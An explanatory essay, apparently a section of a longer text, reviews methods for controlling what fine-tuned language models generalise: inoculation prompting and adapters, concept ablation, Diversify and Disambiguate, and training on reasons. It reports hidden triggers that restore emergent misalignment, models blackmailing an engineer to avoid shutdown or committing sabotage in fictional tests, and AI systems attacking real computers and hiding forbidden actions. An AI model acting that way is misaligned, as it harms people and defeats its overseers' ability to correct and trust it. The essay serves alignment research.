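The inoculated examples also fit the rule "show the unwanted trait whenever the prompt looks roughly like the one used in training." Models seem to learn something like this. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models on three datasets and found that their misalignment disappeared from the standard tests. It came back when the prompt contained the inoculation instruction, a harmless instruction of similar form, or even an instruction with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that a sentence describing the kind of code a model writes could bring out broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code.

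In earlier work, models trained on insecure code seemed to stay well behaved if the training requests presented the code as educational. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on those examples does become misaligned when a test question says it is for educational purposes. The educational framing had limited the bad behaviour to certain prompts without removing it.

Inoculation leaked less when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but neither change stopped the leak completely. Both conditions are closer to how companies train assistants by reinforcement learning, where inoculation is already in use. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that kind of training.

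### Replacing the instruction with removable weights

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to keep the benefit of inoculation without leaving a trigger behind. The method uses LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights, called an *adapter*, to a model and trains only those weights. If *W* is the original model, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train an adapter *A* on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
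2. Freeze *A* and train a second adapter *B* on the real data, running the model with weights *W* + *A* + *B*.
3. Discard *A* and release the model with weights *W* + *B*.

During the second step, *A* already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on *B* to learn it. The training includes no special instruction that the model could associate with the trait.

An adapter can also supply a trait that no instruction could produce. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, enciphered by moving the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second eight places, and so on. The French word "chat" (cat) becomes "jpjd". The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. An instruction to use the cipher has no effect on a model that doesn't know it, and inoculation prompting failed. With an adapter already trained on the cipher,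 the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training answers never contained an ordinary French word.

Riché and colleagues also searched for unexpected triggers in three experiments. After inoculation prompting, sentences such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring out the unwanted trait. After training with the basic adapter, only one kind of prompt they tried did so, and it had the same effect on the untrained model. An automated search for harmful answers also found no new triggers. The researchers call this weak evidence because no search can cover every prompt.

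Across nine experiments with five model families, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Versions that let training adjust the adapter's strength kept more of the wanted trait but also showed more of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals are wide, so it is unclear how much better adapters are on average.

The developer still needs to know the unwanted trait well enough to collect examples of it, but the examples needn't resemble the real training data. Adapters trained on examples unrelated to that data suppressed the trait about as well as adapters trained on matching examples. An adapter with random weights had no effect, so the method works because the adapter has learned the trait, not just because it adds weights.

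### Removing a concept during training

Unlike inoculation, which supplies the unwanted trait during training, *concept ablation fine-tuning* stops the model from using it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues developed the method in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* for cases where several solutions fit the training data equally well.

The researchers start by collecting the model's activations on the training data, or on its own answers to everyday prompts. They divide these activations into separate directions, using a sparse autoencoder or a simpler technique that finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Someone then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and marks the directions that seem to represent an unwanted concept. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model with those directions removed. If **a** is an activation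 and **u** is an unwanted direction of length 1, the model continues its calculation with

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **u**)**u**.

For example, if **a** is (3, 4) and **u** is (1, 0), then **a**′ is (0, 4). Nothing the model computes from **a**′ can depend on the removed part, so the model has to learn to fit the examples another way.

In one test, the model had to complete sentences with the grammatically correct pronoun, but in all the training examples a stereotype about the person's profession gave the same answer. Ordinary fine-tuning led the model to use the stereotype. Ablating the directions for gender and profession eliminated its reliance on the stereotype. In another test, the model saw two multiple-choice questions on different topics and had to learn which one to answer, from data that didn't distinguish between them. Ablation succeeded for 12 of 16 pairs of topics. A later version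 of the work reports that ablation failed when the topics were verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers had trouble finding separate directions for such similar topics.

That later version also tested emergent misalignment. Ablation during training on insecure code reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also reduces misalignment, but models trained with ablation were much less misaligned for the same amount of insecure code. Removing directions a person had picked worked better than removing random ones, so the human judgement helped.

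Unlike inoculation, this method requires the developer to recognise the unwanted concept among many others, which is easy for gender but harder for a concept that people have no word for. The developer doesn't need an example of the model misbehaving or a test that would reveal the misbehaviour. Ablating one wrong solution doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the right one, because it may learn another wrong solution or represent the same concept in a direction the developer didn't remove.

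In the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues, concept ablation did worse on average than both inoculation prompting and adapters. But the researchers knew the unwanted trait in every experiment, so they didn't test ablation where it should be most useful, when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

### Learning several rules and choosing between them

In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed Diversify and Disambiguate, a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the wrong feature before training. It trains several classifiers on the same ambiguous examples and encourages them to give unrelated answers on a separate set of unlabelled cases. A person then labels a few of the cases the classifiers disagree on, and the developer keeps the classifier that gets these right.

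The method measures how closely two classifiers' answers are related by their *mutual information*,

*I* = Σ P(*a*, *b*) log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*)P(*b*))],

where *a* and *b* are the two classifiers' answers to the same case and the sum covers every combination of answers. It is zero if one answer reveals nothing about the other. Suppose the labelled examples are the red daxes and blue feps again, and the unlabelled set has equal numbers of all four kinds of object. Two classifiers could learn any of these pairs of rules.

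| Rules learned by the two classifiers | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0 bits |
| "Both" and "either" | 0.12 bits |
| Shape or colour with "both" or "either" | 0.31 bits |
| Shape twice | 1 bit |

Training that keeps the mutual information low therefore favours one classifier that uses shape and another that uses colour. We can then choose between them with a label on a single blue cube. A second label, on a red sphere, would show whether the true rule was "both" or "either" instead.

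The unlabelled set must include conflict items, which here are blue cubes or red spheres. This requirement is much easier to meet than labelling such items in advance, but it is still hard to meet for rare situations. For example, a company may have millions of ordinary conversations but none in which an assistant could blackmail someone.

An assistant could apply the same idea during a conversation. Given the film and restaurant reviews, it could notice that both sentiment and topic fit the labels, and ask the user how to label a positive restaurant review. The answer would decide between the two, and the user wouldn't have to describe the rule in general terms.

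The assistant first has to notice the ambiguity, and a strong default makes that less likely. Comparing several of its answers often wouldn't help, because they might all agree, as they did on many of the incomplete programming tasks. Diversify and Disambiguate avoids this problem by training for disagreement. An assistant could imitate this by looking for a second reading of the request before it answers. Too many questions would make it tiresome to use, so it would also need to judge when the difference between the readings matters.

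### Teaching reasons

A developer could also describe good behaviour in general and hope that the model applies it to situations not in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempts to do this. The company had tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, blackmailed the engineer.

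The researchers attribute this behavior to a default the model learned in pretraining. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so it covered little that resembled these dilemmas. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

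They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several kinds of conversation. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of text are measured in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
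| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation changed the model's behaviour surprisingly little. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked far better. Training on conversations in which an AI advised users worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used much less text, even though the user had to make the difficult choice and the AI took no action itself.

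Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then revising it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. Conversations about ethical dilemmas were therefore not enough by themselves, and the content of the answers was crucial. But the revision may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons in them made the difference.

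Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the original tests improved scores on those tests but not on the audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall audit score. Anthropic had trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The training had not made the model much safer, so the tests had become a less informative measure of its safety.

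In other experiments, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs before teaching it to hold conversations. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. This is a little like what happened with the toddlers who learned four names for shape categories and then extended unrelated names by shape, because both learners changed how they handled cases outside their training.

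A more recent assessment from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's reasons for the team's new priorities include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

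The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed, mostly in experiments on older and smaller Claude models, that some training carries over to some very different situations. They also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. Lindsey's account is an overall judgement rather than an experimental result, but it covers newer models and their behaviour after release. That judgement is probably the better guide for a developer deciding how far to trust a model in an untested situation.

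### What the developer has to know

| Method | What the developer must provide | Is the wrong feature known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Labelled cases that the wrong rule gets wrong | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | Yes, at least roughly |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the unwanted trait | Yes |
| Concept ablation | A person who can recognise the unwanted concept | No, but it must be recognisable |
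| Diversify and Disambiguate | Unlabelled conflict items and a few labels | No |
| Teaching reasons | A good account of how to behave | No |

An inoculation prompt can work even if it describes the unwanted behavior only roughly. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked on three quite different datasets. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on data with a hidden trigger, a string of characters that always came before a request answered with insecure code. Telling the model that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token", without specifying the string, largely prevented the trigger from working. A developer could therefore inoculate against a failure that is only suspected. A wrong guess seems to do little harm, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they inoculated models trained on clean data, though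 one model became worse at following instructions.

Once developers know about a failure and can measure it, AI may be able to do much of the work of fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks for the failures already existed, so the agents did not have to discover what was wrong.
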